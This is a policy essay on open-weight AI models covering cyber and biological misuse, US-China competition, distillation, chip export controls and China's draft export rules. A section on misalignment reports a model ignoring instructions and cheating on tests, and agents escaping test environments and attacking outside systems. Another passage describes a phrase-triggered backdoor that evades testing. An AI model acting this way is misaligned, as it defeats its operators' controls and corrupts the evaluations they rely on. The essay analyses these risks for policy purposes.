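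A later Axios report mentioned "open-source AI agents" in an attack on Taiwan's government. It is unclear whether the model behind those agents had open weights, because an agent with published code can still call a closed model. Neither report shows an attack that would have failed without an open-weight model.

The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Anthropic discovered the 2025 attacks, and could describe them in detail, because they ran through its service. If the same group had used downloaded weights, no provider would have had a record. Investigators might find traces of the attack on a victim's computers but not be able to tell which model helped write it. Published cases will therefore tend to feature closed models even if attackers prefer open ones.

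### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that engineers using Claude Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown flaws in Firefox, including ones that required complex reasoning about how parts of the browser interact. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, and says the model has found about 2,400 flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that such a model could give companies a cheaper way to check their systems.

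Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He says a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

Both describe real situations. One Firefox update can protect some 200 million users and make an attacker's work on that flaw useless, while a hospital may have to keep using vulnerable equipment for months. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but Mozilla stresses that finding them is only part of the defenders' work. Defenders also have to sort the findings, write the fixes and get them installed. Cheap, capable models are therefore likely to help organisations that update quickly and hurt those that don't. There is no single answer for cybersecurity as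 a whole, and Ament and colleagues decline to give one.

Defenders don't always need open weights. Mozilla did this work with closed models. Open weights matter most to defenders whose requests closed models refuse, who can't afford closed models, or who can't send sensitive logs to an outside company. Attackers have a stronger reason to want a private copy, since a provider that notices an attack will try to stop it.

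### Does restricting one company restrict the capability?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Model Panic* that controls on a single provider mostly determine who can use a capability easily. It points to what happened after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from running many older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. The Japanese company Sakana AI then reported that its system Fugu, which also coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable.

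This is a serious objection to relying on one company's restraint, but the evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Once Anthropic had shown that a particular program contained serious flaws, other people had a better idea of where to look. GLM-5.2, a newer model than those Vidoc and Aisle used, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The restriction probably delayed some attackers, even if it could not contain the capability for long.

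R Street's argument also shows a problem with the marginal-risk test. If attackers can already download GLM-5.2, releasing the somewhat better K3 adds little risk. The same argument then applies to the next model, with K3 as the baseline. A year of such releases can make public a capability that nobody would have released all at once. A single developer can fairly use models already in circulation as its baseline, because it can't recall them. Governments setting rules for every developer should compare what happens if all of them release with what happens if they all wait.

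### What tests show about biology

The main fear in biology is that a model will help someone without expert training make or spread a dangerous disease. Trained scientists can already do much of this work, and much of the knowledge it requires is in published research. An open model adds risk if it gives less skilled people help they could not get from a library or a closed model with its safeguards on.

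CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but many more than American ones, and its answers contained more of the relevant detail. The test measured only willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a long, confident answer full of mistakes would have scored well. Following such an answer might have set an attacker back.

In SaferAI's tests, as reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. It refused none of the tasks whose answers could be used for either medicine or weapons. Yong and colleagues similarly found that Kimi K2.5's abilities in these areas were close to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They inferred that it might help someone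 make such a weapon.

Together these evaluations suggest that open models give out more sensitive information than closed models of similar ability, and that users can remove an open model's remaining tendency to refuse. The evaluations do not establish whether that information would make an attack succeed, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time to correct mistakes, and has to avoid attracting attention.

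A randomised trial suggests that there can be a large gap between the answers AI models give and the laboratory results people achieve with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 153 people with little laboratory experience who attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

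That trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and today's open models are considerably stronger. It also tested novices, while a trained biologist might gain more from a model's help. It is therefore weak evidence about the danger in late 2026, but it does show that a high score on biology questions does not measure the risk of a real attack. There is no publicly documented case of an open-weight model enabling a biological attack.

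### Would attackers keep their advantage in biology?

Amodei's argument for caution in biology assumes that attacks will be quick and vaccines slow.

Covid-19 supports the defensive half of the claim. Scientists designed the leading vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year, and people in many poorer countries waited much longer for a dose. A model that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would have saved little of that time. Defenders also have to protect billions of people from an attacker who may need to succeed only once.

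Amodei's argument has less support where it concerns attackers. Laboratory work slows them too, and a model that speeds up planning may not speed up the practical steps. The trial of novices gives some reason to think that those steps are hard. Amodei compares a fast, successful attack with an ordinary vaccine programme, and the comparison would favour attackers less if most attempted attacks failed in the laboratory.

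The most doubtful part of this argument is the claim that attackers would have a lasting advantage. Some defences work before anyone has identified a disease. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, hospitals can store protective masks and improve their ventilation, and governments can pay for vaccine factories in advance. These measures take years to put in place, so attackers may well have the advantage if a strong biological model becomes public soon. But much of that advantage comes from a lack of preparation, so governments could reduce it by preparing.

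The case for waiting to release a model is stronger in biology than in cyber, even though the evidence of danger is weaker. A company can often restore its files after a cyberattack, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later if the model turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back a release that turns out to be dangerous.

### A misaligned model that nobody can withdraw

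A model can also cause harm when its user has no bad intentions. A misaligned model pursues something that its developer and user did not want. Developers may discover this only after release, when many people have used the model in situations that tests didn't cover.

GLM-5.3 has shown milder problems of this kind. The AI security firm Irregular tested it in 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it also reached some correct answers by cheating.

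Carrying out a simulated attack on request is not misalignment, but ignoring instructions is more worrying in a model that can also hack, because an operator may be relying on those instructions to keep it away from other people's systems. Cheating also makes test scores less reliable, which matters because a developer who can't recall a model depends heavily on tests done before release.

Closed models have caused the most serious known incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these incidents, but it meant each company could stop its agents, retrain the model and replace it for every customer.

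If GLM-5.3 turned out to have a dangerous tendency, Z.ai could publish a warning and a corrected version. Hosts and careful users would probably switch. Others would never hear the warning, or would keep the old version because their products depended on it. Models already fine-tuned from GLM-5.3 might have the same fault, and their owners would have to repair each one separately.

Open weights make such faults easier to study because outside researchers can examine the model directly, test it without the developer's permission and try out repairs. They may find a problem that the developer of a closed model would have missed or kept quiet. But somebody still has to persuade every operator to install the repair, including those who removed the original safeguards on purpose.

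## Do open releases weaken democracies against authoritarian rivals?

People who worry that open models help authoritarian states are usually thinking of China, the only country whose AI developers come close to America's. The debate mixes up four claims:

- Open American models give rivals technology they lack.
- Cheap open models cut the revenue that pays for frontier research.
- If Americans withhold open models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.
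- Compute decides the contest, so release policy matters little.

These claims point to different policies. A government that feared giving technology away would stop American companies from publishing the weights of strong models. One that feared Chinese influence would pay those companies to publish more, and one that thought compute was decisive would concentrate on chips.

### What American weights add to Chinese AI

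In 2024 the strongest open models were American. That year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, explained in *Geopolitical Considerations* that a country short of chips could download an American model instead of paying to train its own, then adapt it for military work such as recognising targets, without the developer knowing. But NTIA called the size of this contribution "unknown". It also pointed out that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT, so rivals could get help from closed models too.

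In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by promoting a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open weights. He called the bill necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary opposing such restrictions from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

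The case proved that researchers linked to the Chinese army would use an American model if one was available, but not that they needed it. A better Chinese model came out within weeks. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

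American open models can still add capabilities in particular fields, even when a Chinese open model is stronger on most tests. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. But gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, with 49.5% to Kimi's 40%.

Chinese developers also learn from American open models. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI list 18 models that Moonshot used for distillation. Seventeen are closed, and the other is gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept it private, Moonshot would have lost very little.

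How much an open release helps China depends on how far it goes beyond what China already has. An American open model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives Chinese developers at most some useful details of how its makers built it. No American company is offering to publish the weights of its best released model, but if OpenAI or Anthropic did, China would save the roughly five months that open developers now need to catch up, and perhaps more if the model were hard to imitate from its answers alone.

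Even if American developers withheld their models, anyone could still use the ones Chinese companies have already published. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI models with the House Select Committee on China, public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

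### Do cheap models starve frontier research?

Companies that sell closed models fund their research from sales and from investors who expect sales to grow. Open models limit the prices these companies can charge, and the strongest and cheapest open models are Chinese. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of leading through frontier models may be losing ground to these cheaper models.

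State support could make Chinese price competition harder for American developers to withstand. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going. Companies with this backing can sell below cost for longer than ordinary companies before they have to raise prices or close, while American developers struggle to match their prices.

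However, the revenue figures show little damage so far. Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey put open models at 4% of what American businesses spend on AI models, with 89% of that going to Chinese ones. Chinese open models therefore received

0.04 × 0.89 ≈ 3.6%

of the total. This leaves out any discounts that closed companies gave to keep their customers, which could be the larger loss.

Even a much larger loss would only delay a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If open competition had reduced that by a fifth, Anthropic would still have taken in $13.4 billion, more than in the previous quarter. Growing at 45% a quarter, it would make up the difference in about eight weeks. The same loss would take longer to recover as growth slows, and it would do more harm to a company with less revenue.

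Investors are a more likely source of trouble, because lower expected profits could reduce research budgets before sales decline. Kimi K3 unsettled investors in July, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to list their shares at valuations close to $1 trillion each. There is no clear case of a frontier developer cutting research because of open models.

The effect on investment is clearer among American companies that publish their own weights. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of them have had trouble raising money because investors doubt that a free model can pay for itself. These companies compete with Qwen and Kimi for the same customers, without a more capable closed model to sell. Cheap Chinese models may therefore weaken America's open developers more than its closed ones.

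None of this is much of a reason to stop American open releases, because Chinese models would stay cheap without them. Washington could keep American businesses away from Chinese models, but those businesses would pay more for AI. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the two House committees recognise that Chinese open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more freedom to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Anthropic or OpenAI loses the revenue when DoorDash saves money this way, but the money stays in the American economy.

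### Whose models the world builds on

The best evidence on who leads in open models comes from Lambert and Brand. They tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out the image generators and small text-sorting tools that make broader counts hard to interpret. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures for six large developers from November 2023 to July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded every model's total downloads daily. They removed suspicious spikes from the older figures and assigned each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

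On this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

| Region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Two other measures also show a shift toward Chinese models. By February 2026, developers were basing 70% of their new adapted models on Chinese ones, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens among the most-used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026.

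Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American investment in open models, so a large Chinese lead helps his case. The count looks sound, but automatic tests inflate downloads, especially of small models, and about three-quarters of the total went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The Chinese lead also comes largely from one company's small models. Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total, and in February 2026 six small Qwen models got as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

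The size of China's lead also depends on which models are counted. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts China's share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year at 41%. Lambert and Brand's totals imply 62% for the year to March 2026. The lower figure probably covers more kinds of model.

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand also calculate

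relative adoption = a model's downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score above 1 puts a model in the top ten for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 never reached 1, although the later GLM-5 scored 20 after a month. The American models had weaker competition at their size, but their scores still suggest that people will choose an American open model when a good one exists.

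That supports the argument in Just Security. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely on a closed one either, so they will adapt whatever open models they can get. If the US government restricted American open releases, these users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese developers would carry on as before.

Meta provided a partial example of withholding open models when it stopped publishing major new Llama models in April 2025. Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from a peak of 37% that January to zero by August, and Chinese models took its place. The Chinese models were also better, so withholding alone may not explain the shift. The shift still shows how quickly users switch when an American supplier falls behind.

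The Chinese lead could disappear, as Europe's did. In January 2024, developers based 58% of new adapted models on European ones, mostly from the French company Mistral. American models then took the lead, and Chinese models later overtook them. By February 2026, Europe's share had fallen to 4%.

### What dependence on Chinese weights involves

The House committees began their investigation in April 2026, partly because Airbnb's chief executive had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees' report compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

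Models are harder to trace than radios on a cell tower. A company can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without customers learning where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing one can take months. But businesses already replace their models often, as the rapid turnover on OpenRouter shows, while a carrier expects its equipment to last many years. A company that keeps its own test questions and data can switch to an American model much more cheaply than a carrier can rebuild its network.

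Using Chinese weights also differs from using a Chinese service. A House investigation found that DeepSeek's service sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to a designated Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A bank that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data, because the weights are only numbers and the bank controls what the surrounding software can connect to.

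Censorship remains in a model after its weights are released, because the developer trains it in. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The results suggest that a user in Taiwan would see far more of this bias than a user in Mexico, and that an English-language test would miss most of it. A company can reduce the bias with fine-tuning, but only if it knows to check for it. The bias could matter a great deal in a school or a news service, but it may never matter in a tool that sorts support tickets.

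Security flaws are harder to rule out. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a request contains a particular phrase. Testers who never used that phrase would find nothing wrong, and reading through the model's trillions of weights wouldn't reveal the flaw either. Banks and power companies therefore have reason to check the code a model writes with separate tools and to limit what the model can do on its own, even without evidence of tampering.

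The more lasting dependence is on future models. Alibaba could stop publishing new versions of Qwen, as Meta did with Llama, or China's government could order it to stop.

Influence over technical standards is the vaguest of the supposed dangers. Just Security predicts that the country whose models the world builds on will have "enduring influence" over standards and security. The House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. These statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants. But Mistral and Llama each accounted for roughly half or more of new adapted models at their peak, and neither gained lasting control.

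Hedlin makes a more modest argument about influence. If the United States proposed safety rules for open models but had no strong open models of its own, Beijing could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. The proposal would be more credible if the rules also applied to strong American open models.

### Chips against distillation

Amodei argued in July that chips matter far more than whether weights are open. Moonshot's behaviour supports this view. The company reportedly wants its next major model, Kimi K4, to be much larger than K3 and has been seeking more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train it (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026). The United States bars the sale of those chips to Chinese companies. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with them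 anyway and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

Distillation works against these controls. Suppose that training a model without help takes an amount of compute C, and that learning from a stronger model's answers saves a fraction f of it. The developer then needs only

(1 − f) × C

If chip controls cut a company's compute in half, distillation that halves the compute it needs would cancel the effect. The tighter the controls, the more a developer gains from distilling. Distillation also becomes more useful as American companies improve their models, because selling access to a better model gives rivals better answers to train on.

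Nobody has published a reliable value for f, and the two governments describe distillation very differently. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, and switched routes when one was blocked. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call these campaigns the "core" of the companies' strategy and say they made development much faster and cheaper.

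Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs, a technique known as distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique.

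The advisory shows convincingly that the campaigns existed but is weaker on how much they explain. One problem is that its dates are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give.

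They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. That is plausible, but Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for two and a half weeks in June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fable's answers are therefore more likely to have improved K3 late in training than to have given it most of its ability. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch. But a small set of excellent examples can greatly improve a model late in training, especially at coding and other long tasks.

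Z.ai's recent releases provide some evidence for both accounts. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November it released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If that claim is correct, Z.ai can make real progress through its own engineering, even though losing access to answers from American models slowed it down.

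### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could argue that it was legal to use advanced Nvidia chips as long as the chips stayed in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November was designed to prevent this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from renting computing power abroad to avoid the limits on physical shipments.

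Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is

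12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is fewer than the 1,024 chips Ai2 used to train the larger Olmo 3, a model nearly ninety times smaller than K3. Chinese companies can still rent enough hardware abroad for experiments and modest services, but a frontier training run would need a licence.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. At the same time, BIS formally removed a 2025 control on exporting certain AI model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. American policy has therefore shifted from controlling weights towards controlling chips.

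The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing, The Business Times reports. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

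A longer wait between releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as competitive on its first day as before. Between releases the lag keeps growing, so

average lag = lag at launch + half the time between releases

K3.1 Pro was about four months behind at launch. Because the lag grows until the next release, it would average seven months if releases were six months apart and ten months if they were twelve months apart. Other Chinese developers might fill some of the gap, but the same rule affects them. The forecasts come from unnamed sources and describe what would happen if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. It may still obtain licences, smuggled chips or more Chinese chips.

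If the forecasts are right, compute will strongly affect who leads at the frontier. Distillation helps a developer catch up more than it helps it take the lead, because a developer can only copy abilities that another company's model has already shown. This offers some reassurance about Amodei's worst case, a Chinese model more powerful than any American one, but a developer that catches up using little compute can use its remaining chips for its own research.

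Chip controls can delay K4, but they have less influence over whose models people use. If K3 were closed, Moonshot would need enough chips to serve every customer. Because the weights are open, American and European hosts can run K3 on their own hardware. The remote-access rule doesn't seem to stop them, since they are providing the computing to their own customers.

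## Will China keep giving its models away?

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and American businesses that pay for open models spend about 90% of that money on Chinese ones. Much of the competition that is supposed to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI therefore comes from firms that the Chinese government can order to stop publishing models. It has not done so, but in October 2026 it proposed export rules that would cover their largest releases.

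### What the companies gain

Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed Chinese start-ups how much attention a free model can attract from investors and talented engineers. Alibaba can also hope that developers who build on Qwen will later rent computing from its cloud business.

A shortage of chips gives companies another reason to release their models' weights. A developer that serves millions of users has fewer chips left to train its next model, and releasing the weights lets other hosts serve many of those users. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a July conference in Shanghai, calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese developers have reorganised their work around it, though they have had to spend engineering time adapting models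 to Chinese chips. The American rule on renting chips abroad has since made the shortage worse, which may have strengthened the case for open release.

These motives weaken as a company becomes better known and gets enough chips to serve its own customers. Alibaba has kept the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, though its small open models still make up most Chinese downloads. Moonshot published Kimi K3 but requires large hosts to negotiate with it first. Both companies seem to have set these limits without an order from Beijing.

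### What the state gains

In March 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Two Loops*, a paper that treats open release as a national strategy. Luong (2026) writes that China has gone "all in" on it. Cheap, open models attract users, and their use and adaptations help developers improve the models, which attracts more users. By March, people had made more than 100,000 new versions of Qwen. Luong adds that openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with limited compute.

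Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief produced with the university's DigiChina project and co-written by Webster, gives the state a smaller role. It describes companies trying various ways to make money from open models, with no approach yet proven over the long term. It says government support has played a substantial part in their success but is not the only reason for it, and that this support is not guaranteed to last.

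Luong's account implies that the releases should continue, because Beijing would damage its own industrial policy by stopping them, while Stanford HAI's implies that they could dwindle one company at a time as free models stopped making money. Alibaba's behaviour fits Stanford HAI's account better, but it also shows how both could be right. Most people who download and adapt models choose small ones, so Alibaba can keep Luong's loop going by giving those away and charge for its best model.

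Open models also help Beijing respond to American chip controls. Webster notes that they undercut the high prices that American companies depend on and may create goodwill towards China. A commentary in the state-run Global Times (环球时报), *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026), claims that China has not answered the American blockade by building another wall, though China had proposed its own export controls on AI four weeks before the commentary appeared.

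### From the July talks to the October draft

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

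In *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD interpreted the talks as a sign that Beijing was worried about its own models' hacking abilities. Reuters' sources described a somewhat different fear, that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. If so, Beijing might want to keep its best models secret, but it might also want Chinese defenders to have them as soon as possible.

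In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. But Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster adds that the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

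Later that month, reports suggested that the restrictions might go into China's export-control catalogue, and industry participants had warned regulators about the effects, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The companies seem to have had some influence. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), two lawyers involved in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept revising the AI entries and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. 玉渊谭天 belongs to the state broadcaster, which has reason to present the process as friendly.

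The commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted technologies, which go through a review.

### Is publishing weights an export?

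Under the draft, publishing weights counts as an export if the model contains a restricted technology that is not already public. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry also lists open-source release among the technology exports that would receive automatic licences, which would be approved more or less on filing. This implies that the rules can cover publication, since companies would otherwise not need a licence.

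| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it abroad in other settings | Export, normally needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export, automatic licence |

The draft would let a Chinese company sell API access to its best model worldwide without a technology-export licence, because API customers never receive the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains oversight of technology transfers. The draft would also make selling API access slightly easier than releasing the weights.

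The draft reportedly sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, attributes them to the same state-media account. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a new model of its size would exceed the second threshold. In July, the science ministry's newspaper, 科技日报, had celebrated K3's size as a national advance (*国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度*, 2026).

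The limit on weights can catch a model that the compute limit misses. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. One that used 100 billion and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

or less than a fifth of the limit, even if it had 3 trillion weights in total. The top-ten test works differently because a model can fall out of the ranking as better ones appear. The commerce ministry also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A company might therefore be free to publish an old model that it could not have published without a licence when it was new.

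Whatever a model's size, the draft would ban its export if it was trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data". The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

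The ban on malicious-code technology could matter more than any of the thresholds, because a company cannot use an automatic licence to export prohibited technology. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, but it can build working attacks on a web browser. If officials decided that this ability made a model prohibited technology, Z.ai could not publish a stronger successor. If they applied the ban only to tools designed for writing malware, open releases could continue much as before. Companies now mainly want clearer guidance on the rules, according to 玉渊谭天.

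Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they transfer any listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, which suits a sale to one customer better than a file anyone can download.

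The interim rule has not stopped releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 23 October, and MiniMax's registration covers some forthcoming models as well as recent ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

### If the releases continue

In the simplest outcome, Beijing adopts the draft roughly as written and approves open releases on filing. American companies would still compete with free models about five months behind their own, at least in cyber, and customers could still choose among many hosts. But Chinese companies might follow Alibaba in publishing good models while selling their best ones. Competition would then stay strong for routine work but weaken for the difficult work that earns the leading companies the most.

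The danger from misuse would keep growing with each stronger release. Beijing would learn of upcoming releases through advance filing, but the ministry has not presented the automatic licence as a safety test. Foreign governments would learn about a model's dangers only by testing it early with the developer's permission, as the British and American testers did with K3, or after it was available for anyone to download.

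Countries that build on Chinese models would keep receiving free upgrades, and more of their software would come to rely on future ones. Before the draft came out, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but its *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised users to stop taking future releases for granted. That advice remains sensible because the government can stop granting even automatic licences.

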